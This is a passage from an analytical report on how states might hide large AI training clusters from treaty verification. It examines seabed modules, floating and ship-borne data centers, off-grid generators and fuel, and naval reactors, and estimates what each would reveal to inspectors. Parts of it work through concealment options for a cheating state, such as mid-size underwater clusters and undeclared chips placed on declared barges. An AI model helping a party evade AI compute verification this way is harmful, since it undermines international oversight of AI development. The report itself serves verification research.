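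The newer site is about 10 kilometers off Shanghai, beside a wind farm. Its first phase has a capacity of 2.3 MW in a single module, according to Zhang's *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (2026). Teague and colleagues gave the same figure in September 2026. The 24 MW cited in many reports, including Tom's Hardware's *China says world's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center*, is the planned capacity after two phases. The module began trial operation in February and full commercial operation in May. More than 95% of its electricity comes from renewable sources, mainly the wind farm, and the grid supplies the rest.

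| | Natick phase one | Natick phase two | Hainan | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the water | 2015 | 2018–2020 | since 2023 | since 2026 |
| Depth | 11 m | 36 m | about 35 m | about 10 m |
| Computers | 1 rack | 864 servers | about 800 servers | 192 racks |
| Power | test scale | 240 kW | undisclosed | 2.3 MW |

HiCloud designed the Shanghai site for a PUE of no more than 1.15. The Chinese government says the site uses over a fifth less power than data centers on land, according to Ammon News' *World's first wind-powered underwater datacentre starts operating in China* (2026). At a PUE of 1.15, a saving that large would require a comparison with a land site whose PUE is about 1.44 or higher. Compared with the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, the saving would be about 4%.

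Two customers, China Telecom and Shanghai Yidian, are installing computing clusters for work that includes AI, according to Data Center Map's *HiCloud Lingang UDC*. El.kz's *China activates world's first offshore wind-powered underwater data center* adds that China Telecom's clusters use GPUs, the type of chip that trains most AI models. Neither source specifies whether the customers train models there or only run finished ones. The 192 racks share 2.3 MW, or 12 kW each, enough for about one eight-chip H100 server per rack. If all the power went to recent AI chips, the module could support about 2,700 H100e, and the full 24 MW could support about 28,000.

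The Shanghai module stands on piles and is only partly underwater, so it is a poor model for a hidden facility. But a growing commercial industry could still help a state cheat. It would train crews and give factories an innocent reason to make pressure vessels, and the state could install undeclared chips in a publicly known module.

### Yards, ships and cables

Satellites cannot image a module 30 meters underwater. Sunlight fades quickly in seawater, and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images at night and through cloud, gets almost no echo from anything below the surface. The module's heat is also hard to detect from above except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues therefore expect underwater data centers to be detectable mainly during construction and repair.

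Teague and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Including its servers and network switches, the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 modules of 2 MW each. No one has demonstrated a fully submerged module with that much power. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the modules. Satellites could monitor those yards for unusual production.

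This probably underestimates the number of possible suppliers. At 36 meters, the water pressure is only about 3.6 atmospheres above the pressure inside the module, whereas submarines dive to hundreds of meters. Many more factories could probably build a vessel for the shallower depth, and a liquid-filled module would be even easier to build. Teague and colleagues also expect the yards to become a weaker clue if companies start mass-producing modules.

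The cables are harder to disguise at this scale. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their identity, position and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and analysts can compare the broadcasts with radar images to find a ship that has switched off its signal. This method fails if the state laid the cable before monitoring began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial job.

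A seabed cluster drawing 150 MW from the grid also needs a substation and transmission lines on shore, just as a land data center does. An offshore wind farm would be a better disguise, because its owner already has a reason to lay power cables and send out crane vessels. The owner could run a module directly from the turbines and report lower output to the grid, though a verifier could compare the reported output with wind records.

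Installing even one module is conspicuous. At Shanghai, the builders carried the data cabin 220 kilometers by sea and used a crane vessel to lower it at 0.1 meters a minute. Subsea Cloud claims that it could reach and recover one of its lighter modules in 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has demonstrated this at scale. With 100 modules full of AI servers, frequent repairs would repeatedly bring barges to the same site. The owner could avoid these visits by installing spare chips and links and leaving broken ones in place, but would then have to buy far more hardware than the training run needs.

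### Sound and sonar

The transformers in a module hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that their whole cluster would produce 127 to 147 decibels, on the scale used underwater, at a distance of one meter. A single offshore wind turbine produces about 156. They assume that the sound fades in shallow water as follows:

Level at distance r = level at 1 meter − 15 × log₁₀(r in meters)

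A listener could pick out the hum where its level is at least about 75 decibels, which gives a maximum detection distance of between 3 and 60 kilometers. Teague and colleagues narrow this to 5 to 20 kilometers because the seabed weakens sound over long distances. One module would be about 20 decibels quieter than the cluster, so by the same formula its maximum detection distance would be only about 160 meters to 3 kilometers.

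The listener would therefore usually have to place sensors inside the suspect's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. The US Navy's seabed network for tracking submarines would be little help there because it depends on a layer of deep water that carries sound over long distances. A standard listening buoy lasts up to eight hours, and two can locate a source by comparing directions. But ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so a module beside a wind farm would be especially hard to identify.

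Sonar gives stronger evidence. A small uncrewed submarine can make images of the seabed with sound, and Teague and colleagues estimate that their cluster would cover 1.7 to 9 hectares, which such a vehicle could survey in a few passes. Its operators would first need to know roughly where to look, since a circle with a 10-kilometer radius covers more than 31,000 hectares. An alert coast guard could also hear the sonar or notice the ship that launched the vehicle. Regular surveys would therefore need explicit permission in the agreement, and a state that refused them would attract suspicion.

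A rival that finds the modules may be able to disrupt them from outside. In a 2024 experiment that Teague and colleagues cite, underwater speakers disturbed hard drives enough to force servers out of a shared storage system within minutes. Solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, would avoid that weakness, but the cable would still be exposed to attack. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed how hard it can be to prove who attacked something on the seabed.

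### Where the seabed would help most

Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would find it easier to build underground or inside an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the chips. The argument is convincing for 100,000 H100e, because a verifier would have many chances to notice work involving dozens of modules and heavy cables. For 1,000 H100e, the seabed adds little concealment, because a container on land with a common type of chiller is already inconspicuous.

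The advantage is probably greatest for mid-sized clusters of around 10,000 H100e. A land site of that size needs a large cooling plant that is recognizable in satellite images. Underwater, the cluster's 8.5 MW would fit in five 2 MW modules or nine 1 MW modules, with no visible cooling plant. The cluster could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, so it might finish before repairs became a serious problem. Nobody has built such a cluster, so this is an inference from the sizes of the parts. The state would still have to buy the chips and keep the crews from talking.

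### Chips aboard submarines

A submarine could carry its own power supply and move, but its computing capacity can only be inferred. The largest nuclear-powered missile submarines in Western navies displace roughly 18,000 tonnes underwater, so their volume is about 18,000 cubic meters. If builders could free a tenth of that for computers, the space would equal about 23 forty-foot containers in volume. At 1 MW per container, the computers would draw 23 MW and provide about 27,000 H100e.

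The engines of a nuclear-powered submarine deliver a few tens of megawatts, so its reactor could probably power a modest cluster if the boat hardly moved. But most of that power normally turns the propeller, so the builders would have to add large generators, along with cooling pumps, and this machinery would make the boat noisier. The owner would also give up one of its most valuable weapons. Only six countries operate nuclear-powered submarines, and their rivals already try to track the boats.

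An uncrewed submarine running on batteries is much less plausible. A 1-megawatt cluster uses 24 megawatt-hours a day. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a good figure for current lithium batteries, storing one day's supply would take 120 tonnes of batteries. The cluster would need about ten days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

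## Data centers on barges and ships

Like a seabed module, a floating data center can cool its chips with the surrounding water, but technicians can also walk in and repair the servers. Google proposed the idea in a 2007 patent filing, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Vessel*. The filing described computers on a floating platform powered by the motion of the sea and cooled by seawater.

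Companies now propose three kinds of floating data center. A barge at a quay gets its electricity and fiber-optic links from shore. A moored platform can instead carry its own generators or draw power from a ship beside it. A vessel in the open sea has to generate its own power and communicate by satellite. Only the quayside barge is in commercial use, and only on a small scale. Bloomberg reported on November 30 that nobody operates a large floating data center, according to Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026).

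### Barges at a quay

Nautilus Data Technologies, an American company, opened a data center on a barge at the Port of Stockton, California, in 2021. The company's page *Stockton 1 Data Center* lists 6.5 MW of IT power in four halls and a PUE of 1.15. A substation on shore supplies the electricity, and two separate fiber routes connect the barge to telephone and cloud companies. The moorings can withstand winds of 150 miles an hour, and the office and warehouse are on land, so the barge is effectively fixed in place.

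Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported in *Nautilus puts Stockton floating barge data center up for sale at $45m* that tenants were leasing 86% of the barge's capacity. One of them is an AI company that contracted for 2.5 MW, according to DCD's *AI company to deploy 2.5MW at Nautilus Stockton floating data center*. That is enough power for about 2,900 H100e. Nautilus now mainly sells cooling equipment and would need a partner to build the other barges it once planned. The industry directory Baxtel still lists the barge as operational on its page *Nautilus Stockton*.

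Keppel, a Singaporean company, is building a floating data center about four times as large. Work on the 25 MW facility began in early 2026 and should finish in 2028, according to w.media's *Singapore's floating data center kicks off construction in Q1 2026* (2026). The project takes up more land (9,870 square meters, for substations, offices and diesel tanks) than water (7,580 square meters). *Keppel eyes constrained markets as next frontier of data centre growth* (Young, 2026) reports that customers have already taken all the capacity. For comparison, Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026) estimates that a data center on land in Georgia with 28 MW of IT power holds about 32,000 H100e.

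The largest project with any signed contract is planned for Texas. Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, and the American developer Mousterian plan to moor two units, each with 50 MW of IT power, near a riverbank and connect them to the local grid. In August 2026 the companies signed a design and engineering contract, which does not commit them to construction (w.media, *SHI and M3 sign agreement to build 50 MW floating data center*, 2026). Samsung's Kim Kyung-hee told Bloomberg in November that the basic design was nearly complete and that the order depended on Mousterian signing a tenant. Samsung aims to have the facility online in 2028 (Giella, *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, 2026).

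Kim also said that Samsung could deliver a unit in about 12 months, a year faster than a comparable project on American land. That figure is untested and covers only the shipyard's work. Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) notes that the project still needs site approvals and a grid connection. Samsung has signed a letter of intent with OpenAI to develop floating data centers, but by June it had no customer contract for a named site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Heavy Industries recruits Greek shipowner and Supermicro*.

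Other quayside projects exist only as designs. Seatrium, a Singaporean shipbuilder, has designed an engineless 30 MW barge with six separate 5 MW modules. A consortium led by the Japanese shipping company NYK announced a concept for existing port quays in October 2026 but gave no site, capacity or construction date. MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026) reports that the consortium considers ports an intermediate step because access, communications and independent power are still difficult farther offshore.

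### Moored platforms with their own power

A small platform of this kind is already operating near Yokohama, Japan. It carries a containerized data center, solar panels and batteries, and the trial will run until March 2027 (Kshetri, 2026, *AI's land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*).

Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL), another Japanese shipping company, has a much larger plan with Kinetics, a subsidiary of the Turkish company Karpowership. They would put 20 to 73 MW of computing on a 120-meter ship and power it mainly from generators on a second ship (Tom's Hardware, *Japanese shipping company partners with Turkish outfit to build a 73MW floating data center*). The companies planned to deploy it in 2027.

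That date now looks optimistic. The two companies have signed only a memorandum of understanding, which records an intention to work together. Tom's Hardware wrote in June 2026 that MOL was building the data center, but in November TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) reported that MOL still wanted to build a ship or convert one. The power supply is much further along, because Karpowership already has 45 floating power plants. Karpowership also signed a memorandum with Seatrium in October that may lead to floating data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Seatrium, Karpowership to develop floating power, digital infrastructure solutions in Singapore* (2026).

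Samsung's 50 MW design can also work without the grid, using fuel cells that run on liquefied natural gas, but the first planned customer site will use grid power. According to TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model*, Mousterian intends to dock its barges beside existing thermal or nuclear power plants, which would shorten the wait for a new connection.

### Vessels that compute in the open sea

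The vessel closest to the design in Google's patent is Ocean-3, a 52-meter steel craft built by the American startup Panthalassa. Waves push seawater up a pipe into a reservoir, and the water then spins a turbine, as in a hydroelectric dam. The waves also move the craft forward, so it has no engine, anchor or cable. It carries AI chips and sends data by satellite. On December 4, The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast* reported that Ocean-3 had reached its last stop before going to sea.

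Ocean-3 will generate only about 30 kW. If all of that went to recent chips, it could power about 35 H100e, still more than twice the 16 that a state could leave unregistered under the MIRI draft treaty. Those chips would take 11 months to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Panthalassa plans a commercial version, Ocean-4, for 2027. It should generate about 200 kW, enough for 235 H100e, which could reach the limit in 50 days.

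Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, has tested a wave generator at sea for 13 months. The generator worked in waves as high as 12 meters but produced only about 10 kW, and less when the waves were small. Mocean now wants to build floats that supply 500 kW each from waves and sunlight, and to group them into clusters of up to 100 MW. A 100 MW cluster would need 200 floats, each with about 50 times the power of the one it tested.

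Waves provide little power for the size of the hull. Ocean-3 is more than 40% as long as MOL's planned ship but would have about 1/2,400 of its maximum computing power. A state that wanted tens of megawatts on one moving ship would therefore need fuel and engines. None of the companies above is developing a merchant ship that trains AI models as it sails. Samsung's fuel-cell platform has much of the necessary equipment, but Kim said the company was designing its facilities for rivers and waters behind breakwaters.

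The table converts each project's stated capacity to H100e at 0.85 kW each, on the assumption that all of it is IT power.

| Project | Form | Capacity | H100e | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus, Stockton | Quay | 6.5 MW | 7,600 | Operating since 2021 |
| Keppel, Singapore | Quay | 25 MW | 29,000 | Under construction, due 2028 |
| Samsung and Mousterian, Texas | Quay | 100 MW | 118,000 | Engineering contract, no tenant |
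| Seatrium | Quay | 30 MW | 35,000 | Design |
| MOL and Kinetics | Moored, with a power ship | 20–73 MW | 24,000–86,000 | Memorandum, planned for 2027 |
| Samsung's larger design | Moored | 200 MW | 235,000 | Design |
| Panthalassa Ocean-3 | Open sea | 30 kW | 35 | Built, about to go to sea |
| Panthalassa Ocean-4 | Open sea | 200 kW | 235 | Planned for 2027 |

### What "approval in principle" certifies

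Several of these designs have an approval in principle from a classification society, a private organization that writes technical rules for ships and checks whether ships meet them. Insurers and flag states rely on its certificates.

Seatrium's barge has an approval in principle, which is given at the concept stage, from the French classification society Bureau Veritas. The society writes in *Seatrium's Floating Data Center* (2026) that it reviewed the general layout, cooling water flow, preliminary stability calculations, marine systems and main safety questions. It found the concept feasible and saw a way for the design to comply with the rules. The approval does not cover detailed drawings or a finished hull, and it is not a permit to moor the barge anywhere. It also does not show that AI servers will work reliably aboard or that a customer has ordered the barge.

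In May 2026 the American classification society ABS (2026) announced an approval in principle for Samsung's 50 MW design. In August ABS (2026) agreed to review that design against its full rules and international shipping regulations, and gave Samsung's 200 MW design an approval in principle. If the 50 MW design passes the review, surveyors would normally still have to inspect the construction before the finished platform could receive a class certificate, and then inspect the platform periodically.

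News reports have often made the projects sound more advanced than they are. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships* (2026) described the early endorsement as regulatory approval. In December, Giella wrote that ABS had approved the 50 MW design in August, but ABS had only agreed to review it.

### Running AI servers afloat

Oil and gas companies have run floating processing plants for decades, so keeping heavy equipment afloat is a familiar problem. In *Floating Data Centers*, Genco argues that the hard part is keeping the computers available almost all the time. He is a vice president of ABS, which earns fees from such projects, but he has little reason to exaggerate this difficulty.

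Waves tilt a hull back and forth, and engines and pumps make it vibrate. Racks of AI servers are heavy, so they need stronger supports than on land, and the pipes and cables between them have to flex without leaking or working loose. Small movements matter because optical connections are already a common cause of failure in large clusters on land. Salt from sea air settles on circuit boards, absorbs moisture and corrodes the contacts. Moisture in the air can also condense on cold pipes and drip onto electronics.

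Samsung and the American server maker Supermicro have agreed to test whether AI servers can tolerate vibration, tilt, salt and humidity for several years. Samsung will work on holding the platform steady and sealing out salt and moisture, while Supermicro will check how the servers perform in river and sea conditions. The companies have described the plan but published no results. Good results would support Samsung's plans for sheltered water, but would be much weaker evidence that servers could work on a ship in an Atlantic storm. Samsung chose an inland river in Texas partly to reduce hurricane risk.

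The Stockton barge is the best existing evidence that ordinary commercial servers can run afloat for years. But it is permanently moored in a river port, so its servers are exposed to little of the motion or salt they would face at sea. Panthalassa tested computing aboard its earlier prototypes, launched in 2021 and 2024, and Ocean-3 should show how well AI chips hold up in the open Pacific.

Access for repairs is probably a bigger difference between the three forms than motion is. Meta's training of Llama 3 averaged one interruption per 2,100 H100-days. At that rate, a 50 MW barge with about 42,000 H100s would have an interruption every 73 minutes, even if being afloat caused no extra faults. At a quay, technicians can walk aboard and trucks can deliver spare parts, but a ship far from land would need to carry its own technicians and parts.

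A vessel like Ocean-3 could hold about 25 H100s with their servers, so at the same rate it would run for nearly three months between interruptions. But a training run spread over 1,000 such vessels would be interrupted about every two hours, and each repair could require sending a boat. The operator would do better to leave broken servers switched off and continue without them, as Hamilton proposed for containers. The hulls would also need maintenance, because seawater corrodes them and marine life grows on them.

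The power draw of AI training also changes abruptly. Genco reports swings of 30% to 60% within milliseconds, which are much harder for a ship's own generators to absorb than for a large grid.

### What a legitimate fleet means for verification

Few legitimate computing barges exist today. If the commercial projects succeed, AI servers arriving at a port or shipyard will no longer be unusual, and a state could explain away an undeclared barge as one more commercial data center.

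Commercial arrangements could obscure who is using the chips. Samsung expects shipowners to buy its platforms and lease them to operators on long contracts, as they do with tankers. The builder, owner, operator and tenant could then be four companies in four countries. Even now, the public does not know which AI company rents space at Stockton, or which river and tenant Samsung and Mousterian plan to use in Texas. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has criticized the developer for not naming the river. A state could use this secrecy to put undeclared chips on a declared barge, as it could in a data center on land.

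This cover works best for a barge at a quay, which is also the easiest form to find. Such a barge stays in one place and needs a substation, moorings and buildings on shore, so fixed-site surveillance still works. Its IT power is harder to estimate. Mousterian's barges would have no air-cooled chillers or fans, so analysts could not use Epoch AI's fan-counting method. If the barge lay beside a power plant, they might not see a new transmission line either. A ship that computes far from land would have much less cover, because the only similar vessels in the commercial fleet are small wave-powered craft.

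A legitimate fleet would also create records. Only a few shipbuilders have announced designs, and the classification societies that review them receive drawings of the layout, cooling and electrical systems. Ship registries record each vessel's name and owner. Under an agreement, inspectors could ask the yards and societies for every floating data center they had worked on and compare the answers with the sites states had declared.

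Even converting an old hull can leave a detailed public record. The Stockton data center sits on the *Eli M*, a 70-meter deck barge from 1969. Professional Mariner's *Lind Marine completes construction of data center barge* reprints a news release in which the shipyard gives the barge's name, age, dimensions and destination. The yard also reports that it made about 125 tons of structural steel repairs and modifications and added a superstructure of 14 steel modules weighing about 700 tons.

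Lind Marine published those details because it wanted publicity, and commercial owners use classification societies because insurers and customers expect them to. A state that converted one of its naval ships in its own yard could avoid both publicity and classification. Classification societies also keep their clients' drawings confidential, so an agreement would have to give inspectors the right to see them. The drawings would not show which chips the owner installed after delivery.

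The records would therefore be most useful against private companies and against states that depend on foreign yards. They would also make it easier to act on a discovery, because inspectors who found more than 16 H100e on an unlisted vessel could prove that a state had violated the MIRI draft without having to show what the chips had computed.

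## Generating power away from the grid

A container site that moves every few weeks has no lasting grid connection, and a ship far from land has none at all, so both need their own generators. Suitable generators are on the market, and AI companies already run large data centers on them. Fuel is harder to hide, because most generators need regular deliveries. Nuclear reactors can run for years without refueling, but few ships have them.

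### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

The American company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 AI chips in four months by trucking in gas turbines and engines instead of waiting for the grid (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*). The smaller turbines supply 16 MW each. Larger ones, adapted from jet engines, supply about 34 MW each and can travel on two trailers. A 50 MW data center with a PUE of 1.1 needs 55 MW, which two of the larger turbines or four of the smaller ones could supply in place of 28 containerized diesel generators.

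Truck-mounted turbines waste a lot of fuel. The best gas power plants use a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and convert more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Pandey and colleagues put these plants at 50% to 80% more efficient than a turbine alone, which implies that a truck-mounted turbine converts about 33% to 40% of its fuel's energy.

Piston engines are usually more efficient, at around 40% to 50%. Small ones supply 3 to 5 MW and can fit in a container. Larger ones supply 7 to 20 MW and are the same machines that power cruise ships, so it is not unusual for a shipyard to order them. Wärtsilä, which makes the larger engines, had contracts for 800 MW of them at American data centers by the end of 2025.

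Most merchant ships would need more generating capacity as well as servers, because their main engine turns the propeller directly and separate generators supply only a few megawatts of electricity. On a large cruise ship, all the engines drive generators and electric motors turn the propellers, so most of the ship's tens of megawatts could power computers if it stayed still. Power ships, such as Karpowership's, carry engines only to generate electricity for sale.

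Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Bloom Energy's units use 6,000 to 7,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas to produce one kilowatt-hour (3,412 BTU) of electricity, an efficiency of 49% to 57%. They emit carbon dioxide but little other pollution. Each unit supplies only 325 kW, so a 50 MW data center would need 170. The units' cores wear out after five or six years.

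| Source | MW per unit | Efficiency | Units for 55 MW | Fuel supply | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-mounted turbine | 16–34 | 33–40% | 2–4 | Gas pipeline or trucks | Trailers, noise, very hot exhaust |
| Small piston engine | 3–5 | 40–45% | 11–19 | Pipeline or trucks | Rows of exhaust stacks |
| Ship engine | 7–20 | 45–50% | 3–8 | LNG or diesel tanker | Heavy exhaust from a ship at rest |
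| Fuel cell | 0.325 | 49–57% | 170 | Pipeline or LNG tanker | Heat and fuel deliveries |
| Floating nuclear plant | 35 per reactor | 23% | 2 reactors | Uranium every few years | A very rare kind of hull |
| Offshore wind turbine | about 15 | no fuel | 8, plus storage | None | Fixed towers |
| Planned wave-powered craft | 0.2 | no fuel | 275 | None | Hundreds of small hulls |

The wind figure assumes that a turbine averages just under half its maximum output. Wind and wave power need no fuel deliveries, but wind turbines stay in one place.

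A commercial plant also needs spare generators. For a 200 MW data center, Pandey and colleagues recommend 26 engines of 11 MW, or 286 MW, so that one can fail while others are in maintenance. A cheater could manage with fewer, since faulty chips interrupt training anyway, but would still need batteries or flywheels to absorb sudden swings in the training cluster's power use. If the engines need minor servicing every 2,000 hours, as in one example from Pandey and colleagues, a plant with 11 engines would need about one service a week, which a ship's crew could do.

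Atomarine, like MOL, wants to put the generators on a separate vessel. Its *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* describes barges with 75 to 100 MW of computing each and a power vessel moored alongside. The power vessel would run on gas at first and on a reactor later. This arrangement would let a cheater replace the power supply without touching the chips, but two vessels moored together for months are easier to recognize than one.

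On land, outdoor turbines are easy to find, though outsiders can miscount them. When campaign groups sued xAI in April 2026 over its turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, they believed there were 33, and the state regulator then put the number at 46. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 59 in satellite images from mid-May, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. Some of the difference is due to turbines that arrived that spring. The regulator exempted the turbines from permits for up to a year because they sat on trailers. Air-quality permits often reveal a data center's size, so analysts can lose this evidence when generators are mobile.

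### Fuel for a ship

The daily fuel requirement follows from the power, the efficiency and the energy in each kilogram of fuel:

Fuel per day = (IT power × PUE × 86,400 seconds) ÷ (efficiency × energy per kilogram)

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about −162°C so that it takes up less space. It contains about 50 megajoules of energy per kilogram. A hull generating at 50% efficiency would burn 2.2 kilograms a second, or 190 tonnes a day, to supply 50 MW of IT power plus cooling and losses. A standard large LNG carrier holds 174,000 cubic meters, or about 78,000 tonnes, enough for 410 days. The same cargo would last just over 20 days with 1,000 MW of IT power, or 23 days if the 1,000 MW included cooling and losses.

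Diesel contains about 43 megajoules per kilogram, so the 50 MW hull would need 221 tonnes of it a day. A mid-sized tanker carrying 50,000 tonnes could supply the hull for more than seven months. Diesel is heavier than LNG for the same energy, but it takes up less space and needs no refrigerated tanks.

LNG also evaporates, typically at 0.1% a day, so a full carrier loses about 78 tonnes daily. A 50 MW ship would burn more than that, but on a ship below about 20 MW the gas would evaporate faster than the engines could use it. Small compute ships would therefore do better with diesel.

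The table also covers fuel deliveries to a land site. It assumes that a diesel truck carries 30 tonnes and supplies generators that are 40% efficient, and that an LNG truck carries 20 tonnes and supplies turbines that are 35% efficient.

| | 1 MW of IT power | 50 MW | 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG burned by a ship | 3.8 tonnes a day | 190 tonnes a day | 3,800 tonnes a day |
| One LNG carrier's cargo lasts | under 3 years, with evaporation | 410 days | 21 days |
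| Diesel burned by a ship | 4.4 tonnes a day | 221 tonnes a day | 4,420 tonnes a day |
| One 50,000-tonne diesel cargo lasts | 31 years | 226 days | 11 days |
| Diesel trucks to a land site | 1 every 5 days | 9 a day | 184 a day |
| LNG trucks to a land site | 1 every 4 days | 14 a day | 272 a day |

The total fuel for a training run depends on the number of operations and hardly at all on the size of the cluster, because a larger cluster burns fuel faster but finishes sooner. At 0.85 kW per H100e and half of peak 8-bit speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 260 megawatt-hours, or about 55 tonnes of diesel at a land site. That is two truckloads, so the need for fuel would be almost no obstacle to a state breaking the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 1,800 truckloads on land, or roughly half an LNG carrier's cargo at sea.

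The cost of fuel is not an obstacle either. If LNG cost $1,000 a tonne, a year's supply for the 50 MW hull would cost about $70 million, compared with about $1.8 billion for the chips at the 2025 price of an H100.

### Refueling as a signature

A ship running 50 MW of computers on LNG could refuel once a year from a full LNG carrier. These carriers are almost 300 meters long and easy to recognize, and energy traders closely track the few hundred in the world. An unexplained stop beside another vessel in open water would attract attention, but there might be only one such stop a year.

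Diesel deliveries are more frequent but much more ordinary. Tankers refuel other ships every day in many parts of the world, and sanctioned tankers often pass oil from ship to ship at sea. A large container ship at high speed also burns roughly 200 tonnes a day, so the quantity would be suspicious mainly if the ship rarely went anywhere. A navy could use its own supply ships, whose meetings with other vessels are routine.

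On land, fuel trucks are inconspicuous at the smallest sizes, because a 1 MW container needs less fuel than many filling stations sell. At 50 MW, nine tankers a day would arrive at a site that sells no fuel, and storing a month's supply would take nearly 10,000 cubic meters of tanks. At 1,000 MW, a truck would have to arrive about every eight minutes, day and night.

A gas pipeline would eliminate the trucks, and so would a site at a gas field, refinery or fuel depot. These are probably the best options for a cheater on land, because such places already have flares, exhaust stacks and large tanks. But they tie the data center to a fixed location, so a state that wants to keep moving its containers has to accept the truck traffic.

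### How much of a reactor's power reaches the computers

A marine reactor's power can mean its thermal power (the heat from the reactor), its shaft power (what turns the propeller) or its electrical power (what the generators produce). Only electrical power can run computers, and it is often a small part of the total.

How easily a nuclear-powered ship can supply a data center depends on how it turns its propeller. *A Review of Maritime Nuclear Reactor Systems* (Holbert, 2025) describes two designs. In one, steam drives a turbine that turns the propeller, and a smaller generator powers pumps and other equipment. In the other, steam drives large generators, and electric motors turn the propeller. When a ship with the second design is stopped, its owner can send most of the power to a data center. A ship with the first design would need new generators to do this.

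According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, a Russian Akula-class submarine has a reactor with 190 MW of thermal power and a 32 MW propulsion turbine, but only two generators of 2 MW each. Even if the crew needed no electricity, the generators' combined 4 MW would support only about 4,300 H100e.

| Vessel | Thermal power (MW) | Shaft power (MW) | Electrical power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
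| Akademik Lomonosov, power barge | 300 | none | 70 |
| Akula-class submarine | 190 | 32 | 4 |
| Taymyr, icebreaker | 171 | 35 | 37, including propulsion |
| Arktika (2020), icebreaker | 350 | 60 | over 60, including propulsion |
| Rossiya, icebreaker due in 2028 | 630 | 120 | 148, including propulsion |
| Nimitz-class aircraft carrier | about 1,100 | about 190 | 64–200 |

The carrier's figures are unofficial estimates, and those for its electrical power differ by a factor of three.

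The Akademik Lomonosov, a 144-meter barge with no engine, is the only floating nuclear power plant in service. It has supplied the Russian Arctic town of Pevek with heat and electricity since 2019. Its full electrical output could support about 75,000 H100e, more than the 50 MW hull could. But it lies in a known harbor, and the town of about 4,000 people would notice if the power went elsewhere.

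Russia's nuclear icebreakers would be better hosts, because they can move and most have electric propulsion. One like the Arktika could power roughly 60,000 H100e while stationary. But Russia has fewer than ten, and Arctic shipping depends on them, so one that stopped escorting ships for months would be conspicuous.

A nuclear ship would also have trouble passing for an ordinary merchant vessel, since only four nuclear merchant ships have ever sailed. Holbert recounts that one of them, the container ship Sevmorput, could not enter some Soviet harbors after the Chernobyl accident.

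### Could naval reactors power a hidden cluster?

In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should track AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers, partly because a data center's power supply may not reveal it. They note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They consider it feasible, though not trivial, for a state to covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over several sites.

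The reactor figures support this conclusion less well than they appear to, because the output described as electrical is probably mostly shaft power. At 4 MW of electricity per submarine, a state would need 50 unmodified Akulas to get 200 MW, and Russia had only about 40 nuclear submarines of all kinds in 2019. If engineers could convert all of an Akula's shaft power to electricity, about six would be enough, but that would mean rebuilding about a seventh of Russia's nuclear submarines.

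There are also fewer ships than reactors. The US Department of Energy (2021) lists 11 aircraft carriers, 50 attack submarines and 18 strategic submarines. Each carrier has two reactors and each submarine has one, which makes 90 reactors in 79 ships. The World Nuclear Association gives 92 reactors for 2017 but also mentions a count of 108 for 2019. It counts just over 160 nuclear-powered ships worldwide. Most belong to the United States and Russia, and all but a few are warships that their owners need for other work.

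The vessels with the most electricity are also the easiest to watch. An aircraft carrier is too large to hide from satellites, has thousands of people aboard and returns to a known base. A submarine on patrol may well avoid detection by rivals, but it has little electricity to spare.

A navy could also put the chips in a building on a base and power them from a carrier at the pier. *Aircraft Carriers Are Becoming Nuclear Power Plants For US Naval Bases* (Griessel, 2026) describes American carriers supplying power to bases. Analysts who monitored the civilian grid would miss that power, and the navy would have good reasons to refuse inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities because it could make verification much harder. But the cooling plant would still be visible, and the training would stop or need another source of power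 when the carrier left.

Refueling would reveal little about whether a nuclear ship carried a data center. American carriers refuel once in a service life of about 50 years, during an overhaul that took four and a half years for the USS Stennis. The overhaul is very easy to see, but it is scheduled decades ahead and is not evidence of computing on board. Running the reactor at high power all year would use up its fuel sooner, because warships spend much of their time well below full power, but a training run of a few months would probably make too little difference for an outsider to detect.

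Scher and Thiergart's broader point does not depend on reactors. They estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW. Two of the larger containerized engines could supply that, burning little more than one truckload of diesel a day. A state could install these engines more easily than it could rebuild a submarine.

### Reactors that exist only as plans

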